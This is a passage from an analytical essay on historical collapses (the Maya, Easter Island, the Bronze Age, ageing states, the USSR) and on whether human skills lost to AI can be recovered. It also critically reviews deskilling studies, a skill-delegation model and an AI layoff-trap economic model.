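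They then raised and lowered rainfall in the model by half from AD 800. The model could reproduce the historical record with or without a drought, so they concluded that other researchers may have overestimated the role of drought. However, they tested a lasting change in average rainfall rather than several failed harvests in a row.

Cave deposits show that the Maya did face such runs of bad years. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stalagmite whose visible yearly layers record each wet season's rainfall in their oxygen. It identifies eight droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, the longest lasting 13 years, from about 929 to 942. For comparison, famines after droughts in the colonial period are thought to have reduced the Maya population by between 20 and 50 per cent.

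The timing doesn't support a simple drought theory either. The last dated inscription at Uxmal, in the north, comes from 907, in the middle of a cluster of droughts, but nearby Chichén Itzá declined at a different time. Some northern cities were growing while the wetter south emptied. Biogeosciences' *New BG Letter* (2025) summarises a study of the southwest lowlands that found no strong sign of local drought and attributed the decline there mainly to social, political or regional causes.

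The predictability of rain may also matter more than the total amount. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* finds that seasonal rain in Belize became much less predictable between 700 and 800, when the first states were failing. Farmers who can't tell when the rains will start may plant at the wrong time even in a fairly wet year. The model shows that exhausted land could have been enough to cause the collapse, but the evidence suggests that the causes differed from place to place.

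### Easter Island

For decades, Easter Island was the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In this account, the islanders felled their palm forest, partly to move their giant statues, and ruined their soil. Their population then fell from perhaps 15,000 to a few thousand in the 1600s. The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor built a well-known model of the story in 1998, with only two variables, population and resources.

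*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) states that recent research has proved this account of Easter Island wrong. The forest did disappear, but the population was probably never as large as the account assumes. In 2024, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to measure the islanders' stone-covered gardens and found enough to support about 3,000 people, close to the number early European visitors reported. The same year, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 islanders and found no trace of a crash in the 1600s. The population did crash in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders seized about 1,500 people and smallpox killed many of the others. By 1877 only about 110 were left.

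*Modelling the long-term evolution and collapse of societies* presents Easter Island, Rome and the Maya as three cases of the same loop between complexity, resources and returns, each matching the archaeological record. If such a model can match a collapse on Easter Island that never happened, a good match is little evidence that the loop was real. Rome and the Maya cities did decline, but showing that the loop caused their decline requires evidence from outside the model.

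### The Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, the states of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for bronze, which is made from copper and tin. Most of the copper came from Cyprus, but some of the tin came from as far away as Central Asia. A ship that sank off Uluburun, in Turkey, about a century earlier was carrying ten tonnes of copper and one of tin. Within a few decades of 1200 BC, the Hittite empire and the Greek palaces had fallen, and attackers had burnt the Syrian port of Ugarit. Historians often date the whole process to 1177 BC, although Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, stresses that it took decades.

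The archaeologist Eric Cline argues that the states' dependence on one another helped cause their collapse. When one failed, its partners lost metal, grain and revenue. They could then pay for fewer soldiers, which left the trade routes more exposed to raiders. Letters from the period mention grain shortages and enemy ships. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues found signs in tree rings of a severe drought in central Anatolia from 1198 to 1196 BC, around the time the Hittites abandoned their capital.

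The main difficulty is that a shared shock would leave much the same evidence as a chain of failures. If drought and raiders struck each state directly, broken trade links may have added little to the damage. The archaeologist Jesse Millek reviewed 153 supposed destructions from around 1200 BC and concluded that about three fifths were misdated, poorly supported or imaginary. Egypt and Assyria survived, much reduced, and the Phoenician ports later prospered. Trade may have spread the damage, but nobody has enough data to estimate how much the feedback loop amplified it.

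### Whether states grow more fragile with age

In an early statistical study of 42 empires, Samuel Arbesman found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp and a colleague later compiled the Mortality of States dataset, which covers more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed the premodern states in that dataset and found that their risk of ending rose steeply with age for about two centuries and then levelled off.

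Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of a BBC article by Kemp, describes a sample of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The team found the same pattern among 291 states in Seshat, a separate databank maintained by archaeologists and historians.

The important result is that a state's risk of ending rises with age. News reports mostly repeated that states last about 200 years, but an average lifespan is no evidence of ageing. If every state had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, regardless of age, the average would also be 200 years. Roman describes a principle that things that don't naturally perish can be expected to last longer the longer they have already lasted. The rising risk contradicts this principle, at least for young states.

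Part of the rise may come from missing data. A state that lasted only ten years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia of empires, which makes young states look safer than they were. This probably can't explain a rise that continues for two centuries, but it could exaggerate it. The levelling off might mean that states stop becoming more fragile with age, or that the weakest have already gone.

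Scheffer and colleagues suggest several causes of ageing in states, including environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, but their data can't separate the effects of these causes. Some direct evidence of weakening comes from early European farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from shocks shortly before they collapsed. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the data needed to check this don't exist for most premodern states.

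A more basic problem is that the dataset records the date when historians agree a state ended, whether it fell apart, lost a war or only changed its rulers. When the Qing replaced the Ming as rulers of China in 1644, they kept most of the existing administration and its examinations. A list of dynasties counts this as an end, although China had not collapsed in Tainter's sense. Rome's change from republic to empire also counts as an end.

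The ageing pattern remained when the researchers removed dynasties, which is reassuring, but the other endings still include different kinds of event. CSER's *The Mortality of States Index (MOROS)* describes a stricter definition, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This excludes coups but still counts a state that prospered as a province of its conqueror.

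The main list also leaves out 30 societies because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete and Easter Island, which are among the most famous cases in the study of collapse. The dataset is good evidence that old governments were more likely to lose power than young ones, but it is much weaker evidence about how often whole societies broke down, or about an economy in which machines do most of the work.

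### Whether collapse left ordinary people better off

Most written accounts of collapse come from people who had a lot to lose, such as emperors, nobles and scribes. *The people's history of collapse* argues that historians have relied too heavily on these accounts. Peasants who no longer had to pay taxes or fight in distant wars may have been glad to see the state go. Skeletons from central Italy give this some support, because people there were shorter under Roman rule than before or after it, and height partly reflects childhood diet and disease.

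Other remains suggest that life got worse. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) finds much continuity in language, religion and literature after the western Roman Empire fell, but the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins has shown that the quality of everyday goods declined. Good pottery and tiled roofs, which even fairly humble Italians had once owned, became rare. In the Pueblo collapses, violence rose while population and harvests fell.

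Taller skeletons also come only from people who lived through the collapse or were born after it, so they leave out those it killed. English wages rose after the Black Death because so many workers had died, and that doesn't make the plague a benefit. The claim that collapse can leave people better off is most convincing for farmers who had been paying heavy taxes and could feed themselves without the state, and least convincing for people in cities, who depended on others to bring them food.

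### The Great Depression and the Soviet breakup

Two twentieth-century cases, one American and one Russian, are a better guide to what happens when an industrial economy fails. The figures below come from both countries' official output statistics, a 2009 study of the American case by José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux, and a 1998 study of Russian mortality by Francis Notzon and colleagues.

| | United States | Russia |
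|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 26% (1929–33) | about 43% (1990–98) |
| Life expectancy | Rose from 57.1 to 63.3 years (1929–32) | Fell from 63.8 to 57.7 for men and from 74.4 to 71.2 for women (1990–94) |
| Output back at its old level | 1936 | about 2007 |

In the United States, about 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and by 1933 a quarter of workers were unemployed. Suicides increased, but deaths from most other causes fell. Recovery began in 1933, when the government inspected the banks, insured deposits and took the dollar off gold. This balancing feedback took about four years to begin, but courts, schools and local governments were still in place. The American figures understate the harm the Depression did, because mass unemployment in Germany helped bring the Nazis to power.

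The Soviet Union collapsed as a state in 1991, when it split into 15 countries, and its system of central planning disappeared. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in *Disorganization* (1997) that the end of central planning broke the supply chains the planners had held together. If a factory needs parts from ten suppliers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to deliver, the chance that at least one part is missing is about 40 per cent. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell most for goods that needed many different inputs, which is consistent with their argument.

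The statistics probably exaggerate the fall in living standards, since Soviet factories had made many goods nobody wanted and officials missed much of the new private trade. The deaths are harder to dismiss, though heavy drinking accounted for many of them, and some researchers think the end of an earlier campaign against alcohol would have raised mortality even without the breakup. Ukraine's economy fared worse than Russia's and had still not regained its 1990 output when Russia invaded in 2022.

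Russia nevertheless kept its power stations, railways, schools and most of its government offices. An industrial society can apparently lose two fifths of its output without losing most of its complexity, although a very large number of people may die.

### What carries over to an automated economy

Modern societies are more connected than past ones, which could make collapse either less or more likely. A Maya city had no pack animals, so it could import little food when a harvest failed, whereas a modern country can buy grain from another continent. Scheffer thinks international cooperation may now have a stabilising effect. But Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) cites Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as shocks that global connections made worse. An automated economy would probably be safer from local disasters but more exposed to the failure of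 something that everyone uses, such as a leading AI model.

Speed makes modern society more fragile on balance. The decline in Roman and Palmer's model takes centuries, and even the Bronze Age states failed over decades, but software can fail everywhere within minutes. Engineers can also send out a repair within hours, so the speed of failure matters less for technical faults than for damage that needs a new law or a new generation of trained staff. Passing laws and training staff are not much faster than they were a century ago.

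For rich countries, the most worrying difference from past societies is that few people can grow their own food. Most of the Maya were farmers, but fewer than 2 per cent of American workers are. When wages and pensions went unpaid in Russia in the 1990s, families relied on their garden plots, and by the end of the decade households grew about nine tenths of the country's potatoes. City dwellers without land or farming experience couldn't do that. The danger is smaller for humanity as a whole, because about a quarter of the world's workers still farm.

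Machine labour removes one historical cause of collapse, the death of workers from plague or famine, but also one historical remedy, the movement of workers into farming. An automated economy could keep producing food and medicine through an epidemic that would have emptied a Maya city. In the Maya model, however, builders return to farming when food runs short, which they can do because people are versatile and already have to eat. A data centre can't be turned into a farm, and general-purpose robots could take over farm work only if they still had electricity and spare parts.

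Stored knowledge mostly makes modern societies safer. Greece lost writing after the palaces fell because few people outside them had used it. Today billions of people can read, and libraries around the world hold copies of the same books. An AI model that runs on a local computer could also teach people how to purify water or repair a generator. But records that exist only in distant data centres could still be lost, as could practical skills that nobody has written down.

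Ancient societies got nearly all their energy from crops, wood and animals, which grew back within a few years or decades if people let them. Modern societies use far more energy and draw it from more sources, so they have more to fall back on if one fails. But they also depend on continuous electricity, which makes them more fragile in a complete failure. Rebuilding from nothing would be harder than the first time, because miners have already taken most of the coal and metal that was easy to reach, though survivors would have dams, solar panels and huge amounts of scrap metal.

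Outside societies have sometimes helped a collapsing society and sometimes exploited it. Foreign governments sent food and loans to Russia in the 1990s, whereas outsiders nearly wiped out the people of Easter Island. A country whose automated systems failed might receive foreign engineers, replacement equipment and grain, but a rival might also exploit its weakness. Neither would be likely if every major economy depended on the same systems and lost them at the same time. There is no historical precedent for recovering from such a widespread failure, because some neighbouring states survived even in the Late Bronze Age.

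## Whether human skills lost to automation can be recovered

A society whose automated systems failed would recover faster if people could still do the work themselves. Deskilling, the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task, could slow that recovery. It may also form a reinforcing feedback. When people delegate a task to AI, they get less practice and become worse at it, so the machine's advantage grows and they delegate more.

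Researchers have mostly measured the middle of this loop, by testing how well people work without AI after a period of using it. Evidence for the last step, in which lower skill leads to more delegation, comes mainly from interviews and models, so nobody can yet calculate the loop gain.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in the bowel. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after,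 they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations.

The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the number of examinations had also nearly doubled after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres with the best results beforehand also fell the most, perhaps partly because those earlier results had been lucky. With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so either the doctors had become worse even with help or fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

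Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the decline should be easier to reverse than if they had forgotten the skill.

A Norwegian trial tested this more directly by taking the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

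| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while still using AI on other days. But the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group may have been improving anyway, which would hide a loss.

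*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, which followed 53 doctors over three years. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unassisted examinations, and the others showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That result is so far an early warning that two later studies have failed to confirm, although many articles cite it as proof that AI makes doctors worse.

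### Pupils and pilots

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version that gave hints without revealing answers, and a third had no AI.

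KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

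Random assignment makes it much more likely that the chatbot caused the difference. But the students were reviewing material they had recently covered in class, so the difference probably reflects what they failed to learn rather than an established skill they lost. This may be worse for a society in the long run, because someone who never learned a subject has to learn it from scratch, while a doctor who has stopped paying attention can start again.

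Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, report that 38 per cent failed basic awareness tasks, which would be six of the 16. The study had so few pilots, and no earlier test to compare with, that it can't show how much skill anyone had lost or how quickly practice would restore it.

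### An accounting firm that had to relearn its work

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what relearning involved at a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees. The firm had used specialised software for years to calculate how much value its clients' buildings, vehicles and equipment lost each year. The calculation is complicated in Finland because the accounts and the tax return can follow different rules. In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

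The accountants had forgotten more than they realised. They couldn't tell the managers which features they needed, because the old software had done some steps without their noticing. One of these steps then went undone for two years, until the figures in the balance sheet no longer matched.

To regain their skills, the accountants studied the regulations and copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic. They compared their new calculations with old records, wrote manuals for one another and took outside courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the company that had made the software. They regained the ability to do the work, although it took far more of their time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could find only three people who had used both systems, and one of them was learning to do the work by hand for the first time.

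*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same firm, describes the feedback behind the loss. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its results and paid little attention in training sessions. As they understood less, the task would have become harder to do by hand, which made the software more attractive. The firm had appointed one accountant to keep everyone's knowledge up to date, but that person left soon after the managers dropped the software.

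*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites the firm's experience to argue that shutting down an AI system does not by itself restore the human capacity it displaced. That is right, and the firm's experience is a good example of hysteresis. But the staff did recover the skill with effort, because the rules existed in writing, the old records were still available, and outside experts had kept the skill. If every accounting firm in Finland had lost the same software in the same month, few could have hired the people who made it.

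### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues express the loop in two equations. *H* is human skill and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

change in *D* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn at speed *α* and forget at speed *β*. They learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. In the second equation, *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating; *γ* and *δ* set how strongly they respond to each.

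At the baseline values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.03 for *β*, someone with a skill of 0.8 starts to lose skill once they delegate more than about a quarter of their tasks. As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one where people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and another where they have no skill and delegate everything. A population near either state tends to move towards it.

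Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and an AI that failed in 5 per cent of steps. The people's average skill at the end depended heavily on the AI's capability.

| AI capability *K* | Human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

One paper concludes from a model that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85. It estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. It acknowledges that the threshold is only a prediction and has not been observed.

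There is good reason to doubt the exact figure. In the equations, the skilled state is stable for any *K* below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at lower *K* in the simulations to random variation, which pushes people out of that state. The result also depends on where people start. The simulated population starts with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates a tenth of its tasks, whereas American workers in 2026 used generative AI for less than a tenth of their working hours.

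For their main test, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores with three parameters. But they had no data on delegation, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. The fit therefore shows at most that scores fell more where internet use was high, which could have many causes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish causation. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, which they apparently don't count as a parameter, although they count the equivalent numbers in the rival models. This makes their model look simpler than it is.

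### Whether the model's losses are permanent

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover its skills. They say that recovery from zero skill takes about 1/(*αε*) steps, or 2,000 at the baseline values.

Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, *D* is 0 and the equation becomes

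change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)

Solving it for the time *t* that skill takes to rise from 0 to one half gives

*t* = [ln(1 + 2*ε*) + ln(1/*ε*)] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)]

With *ε* at 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 steps. The figure of 2,000 assumes that people keep learning at the pace of a complete beginner. In the equation, they learn faster as they gain skill, because *H* soon becomes much larger than *ε*. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same *ε*, which is almost exactly what the equation predicts if skill starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

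Reducing *ε* to 0.001, so that beginners learn a tenth as fast, lengthens the recovery only from 92 steps to about 138. The loss would be permanent only if *ε* were exactly zero, meaning that nobody could learn from scratch.

Converting these steps into years is difficult because Park and colleagues don't say how long a step is.

| If one step is | Time to regain half the skill | Time implied by 2,000 steps |
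|---|---|---|
| a week | 1.8 years | 38 years |
| a month | 7.6 years | 167 years |
| a year | 92 years | 2,000 years |

The baseline forgetting rate of 0.03 per step is close to the 0.02 per week estimated from the Polish doctors, which suggests that a step is about a week and that skills recover within two years. The fit to school scores gives a much lower *α* of 0.013, apparently per year, so recovery would take about 350 years. This *α* can't be the speed at which people learn, because children who start with no mathematics learn a good deal of it in ten years of school.

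The dependent state lasts in the model because the second equation gives people with no skill no reason to stop delegating. That is plausible while the AI works. However, the state remains stable even if *K* falls to 0, because people go on copying one another and delegating to a machine that can do nothing. In reality, people would have to practise if the machine stopped working, as the Finnish accountants did. The model is therefore a reasonable argument that people could drift into dependence, but it doesn't support the claim that they couldn't get out.

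### When a profession stops training people

People relearn skills much faster with a teacher, but a society can run out of teachers. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that this could happen without anyone intending it. AI produces work that looks as good as a junior employee's, so managers conclude that it has the same abilities and stop hiring juniors. But people learn to do senior work in junior posts, mostly by doing simple tasks under supervision. The firm saves money at first, then finds years later that it has nobody to promote.

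Rohde's paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how many junior jobs have disappeared. Some of its evidence is also getting old, including a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools. Improvements in AI would weaken Rohde's point that firms are overestimating it, but would give firms even more reason to stop hiring juniors.

A simple calculation shows how the loss could become hard to reverse. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts who each work for 40 years, so 25 retire and 25 join every year. Training takes five years, and each expert can train one person at a time. Recruitment then stops for a while before the profession tries to rebuild.

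| Years without recruits | Experts left | Years to reach 1,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750 | 5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 |
| 30 | 250 | 20 |
| 35 | 125 | No expert has time to finish training anyone |

The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever people learn mainly from practitioners. For the first two decades, the damage is easy to repair but hard to notice, because plenty of experts are still working. The last stage is a threshold because, after 35 years, 125 experts remain but all of them will retire within five years.

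Real professions have more ways to recover. Retired experts can return to teach, other countries may have kept training people, and newcomers can learn a lot from books, recordings and trial and error. These routes work best for knowledge that people can write down, such as the Finnish tax rules, and less well for judgement that experts can't easily put into words, which Rohde calls tacit knowledge. A government that stopped recruiting junior specialists would also have trouble recovering this kind of judgement.

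Schools might also become worse at passing on skills. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a draft study by Alp Sungu and colleagues, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey in 2025. Sungu, who also worked on the earlier experiment with GPT-4, thinks quality suffered because some teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. If that is common, AI could weaken learning because students would practise less and their teachers would prepare less.

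### When a lost skill doesn't matter

One counterargument is that people have always lost skills to machines and have usually been better off. Few people can do long division quickly, and it rarely matters, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete, such as changing gears by hand in a car. Maintaining such skills takes time that people could spend learning something more useful.

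The reply is strong even in medicine. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose by four percentage points where hospitals adopted AI and fell slightly elsewhere. Suppose AI raises detection by four points when it is on and, taking the Polish result at face value, lowers it by six when it is off. AI would then raise detection overall unless doctors worked without it in more than 40 per cent of examinations.

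But that average holds only if AI outages are scattered, so that only a few patients are affected at a time. A broken calculator can be replaced with one from the next room, but thousands of hospitals that relied on one AI service could all lose it on the same day.

Reliability also doesn't help if someone withdraws the tool, as the Finnish managers did with software that was working. People could also lose a tool because its supplier went out of business or raised its prices, or because a foreign government cut off access. Lost skill then matters to the extent that people need the work done before they can relearn it or find another supplier. A hospital, power grid or water company might have only hours to do either, while an accounting firm can correct its books two years late.

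The calculator comparison is weakest where people remain responsible for checking the machine. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for tax reports that they no longer understood well enough to check. If a calculator shows 50 times 20 as 100, most people can notice the mistake because schools still teach arithmetic. With a harder task, someone who has lost the skill may accept a wrong answer for years, and the AI will seem reliable mainly because nobody can catch its mistakes.

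Some skills are also the foundation for others. Calculators replaced arithmetic, a narrow skill that Park and colleagues estimate makes up less than 1 per cent of the mental tasks in daily life. They assume AI could take over about 80 per cent of those tasks by 2030. Someone who gives up one skill can spend the time on another, but in the two-skill version of their model, this helps only until AI can do the second one too.

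### Compulsory practice and manual fallbacks

If disuse causes the loss, regular practice should prevent it. In Park and colleagues' simulations, an unreliable AI protects human skill because people sometimes have to work without it. At a capability of 0.90, final skill is 0.127 when the AI never fails and 0.346 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

Planned practice has much the same effect. The next table also uses a capability of 0.90 and includes the background failure rate of 5 per cent.

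| Share of work that people must do without AI | Human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20 per cent rule, or one day a week without AI, because it preserves 92 per cent more skill than no rule. Even with this rule, people end up with less than two fifths of the skill they started with. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps skill above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

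The Polish doctors' results cast doubt on this remedy. After the AI arrived, they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, far more practice than Park and colleagues propose, yet their detection rate fell. They may have lost skill despite that much practice, or they may only have been paying less attention, in which case lack of practice was probably not the cause.

The type of practice may matter more than the amount. In the Turkish experiment, having the AI give students hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, even though they used it throughout. The Finnish software had a feature that explained each of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it because they didn't need to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers may have to make staff use such features.

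A manual fallback also has to be usable, not just documented. The Finnish firm's experience suggests keeping old records readable, writing down every step the software performs, and having several people who can do the work in case one leaves. The surest test is to switch the system off for a day and see what goes wrong, which would have revealed the accountants' missing step much sooner.

Like keeping spare staff and reserve stocks, practicing skills and maintaining fallbacks put a firm at a disadvantage in normal years unless a regulator requires its rivals to do the same. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low, but this is a recommendation, so airlines can ignore it.

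## Whether layoffs could set off a lasting fall in demand

People who lose their jobs to AI lose their pay as well as their practice, which leaves them with less to spend at other companies. This suggests a second reinforcing feedback, in which firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, sales fall, and firms respond by replacing more workers. Each firm may save money at every step even as firms collectively lose customers.

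Firms have long replaced workers with machines when that was cheaper, and households that lose income spend less. It is doubtful that the resulting fall in sales would lead firms to automate further, because they might put off buying new technology instead.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the first part of the loop. In the model, *N* identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Each automated task puts one worker out of a job.

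A person costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and the cost of fitting AI into the next one rises steadily at a rate *k*. A laid-off worker recovers a share *η* of the lost pay, through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share *λ* of their income on these firms' goods. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' total revenue by

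*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

The firms split the market equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate a smaller share, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose there are ten firms, with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 but reduces the ten firms' total revenue by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, of which that firm loses 0.035. Each firm automates until fitting AI into the next task would cost 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665, which happens at 66.5 per cent of its tasks. If the firms acted together, they would stop at 35 per cent.

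| | Tasks automated | Workers' income per original job | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | 0.76 | +0.061 |
| Each firm decides alone | 66.5% | 0.53 | +0.012 |

When owners decide alone how much to automate, they automate too much. They get only about a fifth of the extra profit they could have had, and workers lose nearly half their income instead of a quarter.

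Firms would have reason to keep automating even if they foresaw the fall in demand. If nine firms stopped automating at 35 per cent and the tenth went on to 66.5, the tenth would gain about 0.05 per task and cost the others about 0.10 between them. It would gain the same amount whatever the others did. The problem also gets worse with more competitors, since a monopolist would stop at 35 per cent but two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent.

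### Why only a tax solves the problem in the model

A policy changes a firm's decision only if it changes what the firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income gives firms the same extra revenue however many workers they replace, so they would still automate 66.5 per cent of tasks. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement. Giving workers a share of the profits reduces automation slightly, because some of the money returns to firms as sales. Even if workers received all the profits, automation would fall only to 63.6 per cent.

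Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes the firm's rivals. In the example, the tax is 0.35 − 0.035 = 0.315. The firm then stops at 0.7 − 0.315 − 0.035 = 0.35, as it would if all ten firms decided together.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that only this tax works depends on laid-off workers continuing to lose income. If retraining or new jobs restored all of the workers' pay, *η* would be 1, *ℓ* would be zero and there would be nothing to correct. If the workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this, but count retraining as only a partial remedy because displaced workers have usually recovered less than they lost. They also accept that a basic income could be worth having for its effect on living standards.

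### Too much automation, but no spiral

The model leaves out the last link in the loop, from falling sales to further layoffs, so its loop gain is zero. The firms all choose how much to automate once, at the same time, and their sales don't affect the choice. If demand from outside the model fell by half, the ten firms would still automate 66.5 per cent of their tasks.

Two of the paper's extensions add balancing feedbacks. In one, laid-off workers compete for jobs and push wages down, so AI saves firms less money and they use less of it. In the other, AI produces more per task than a person does, and firms automate partly to win a bigger share of the market, a motive that weakens as the market shrinks.

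Firms in the basic model also sell everything they make, because the price falls until they do. Weaker demand therefore lowers prices and profits but never leaves factories idle. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in their introduction that firms could in the extreme reach "boundless productivity and zero demand", but their equations don't produce that outcome. They expect the problem to be worse in an economy with many sectors, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others, and they mention a possible spiral but don't model it. They do show that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

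### The Citrini scenario

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published by the investment research firm CitriniResearch in February 2026, describes the full spiral. It is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028, and the firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, firms with weak sales buy more AI to protect their profits. One company cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall, so a slump doesn't stop the spending on AI. This example answers the doubt about the last link, but the company is invented.

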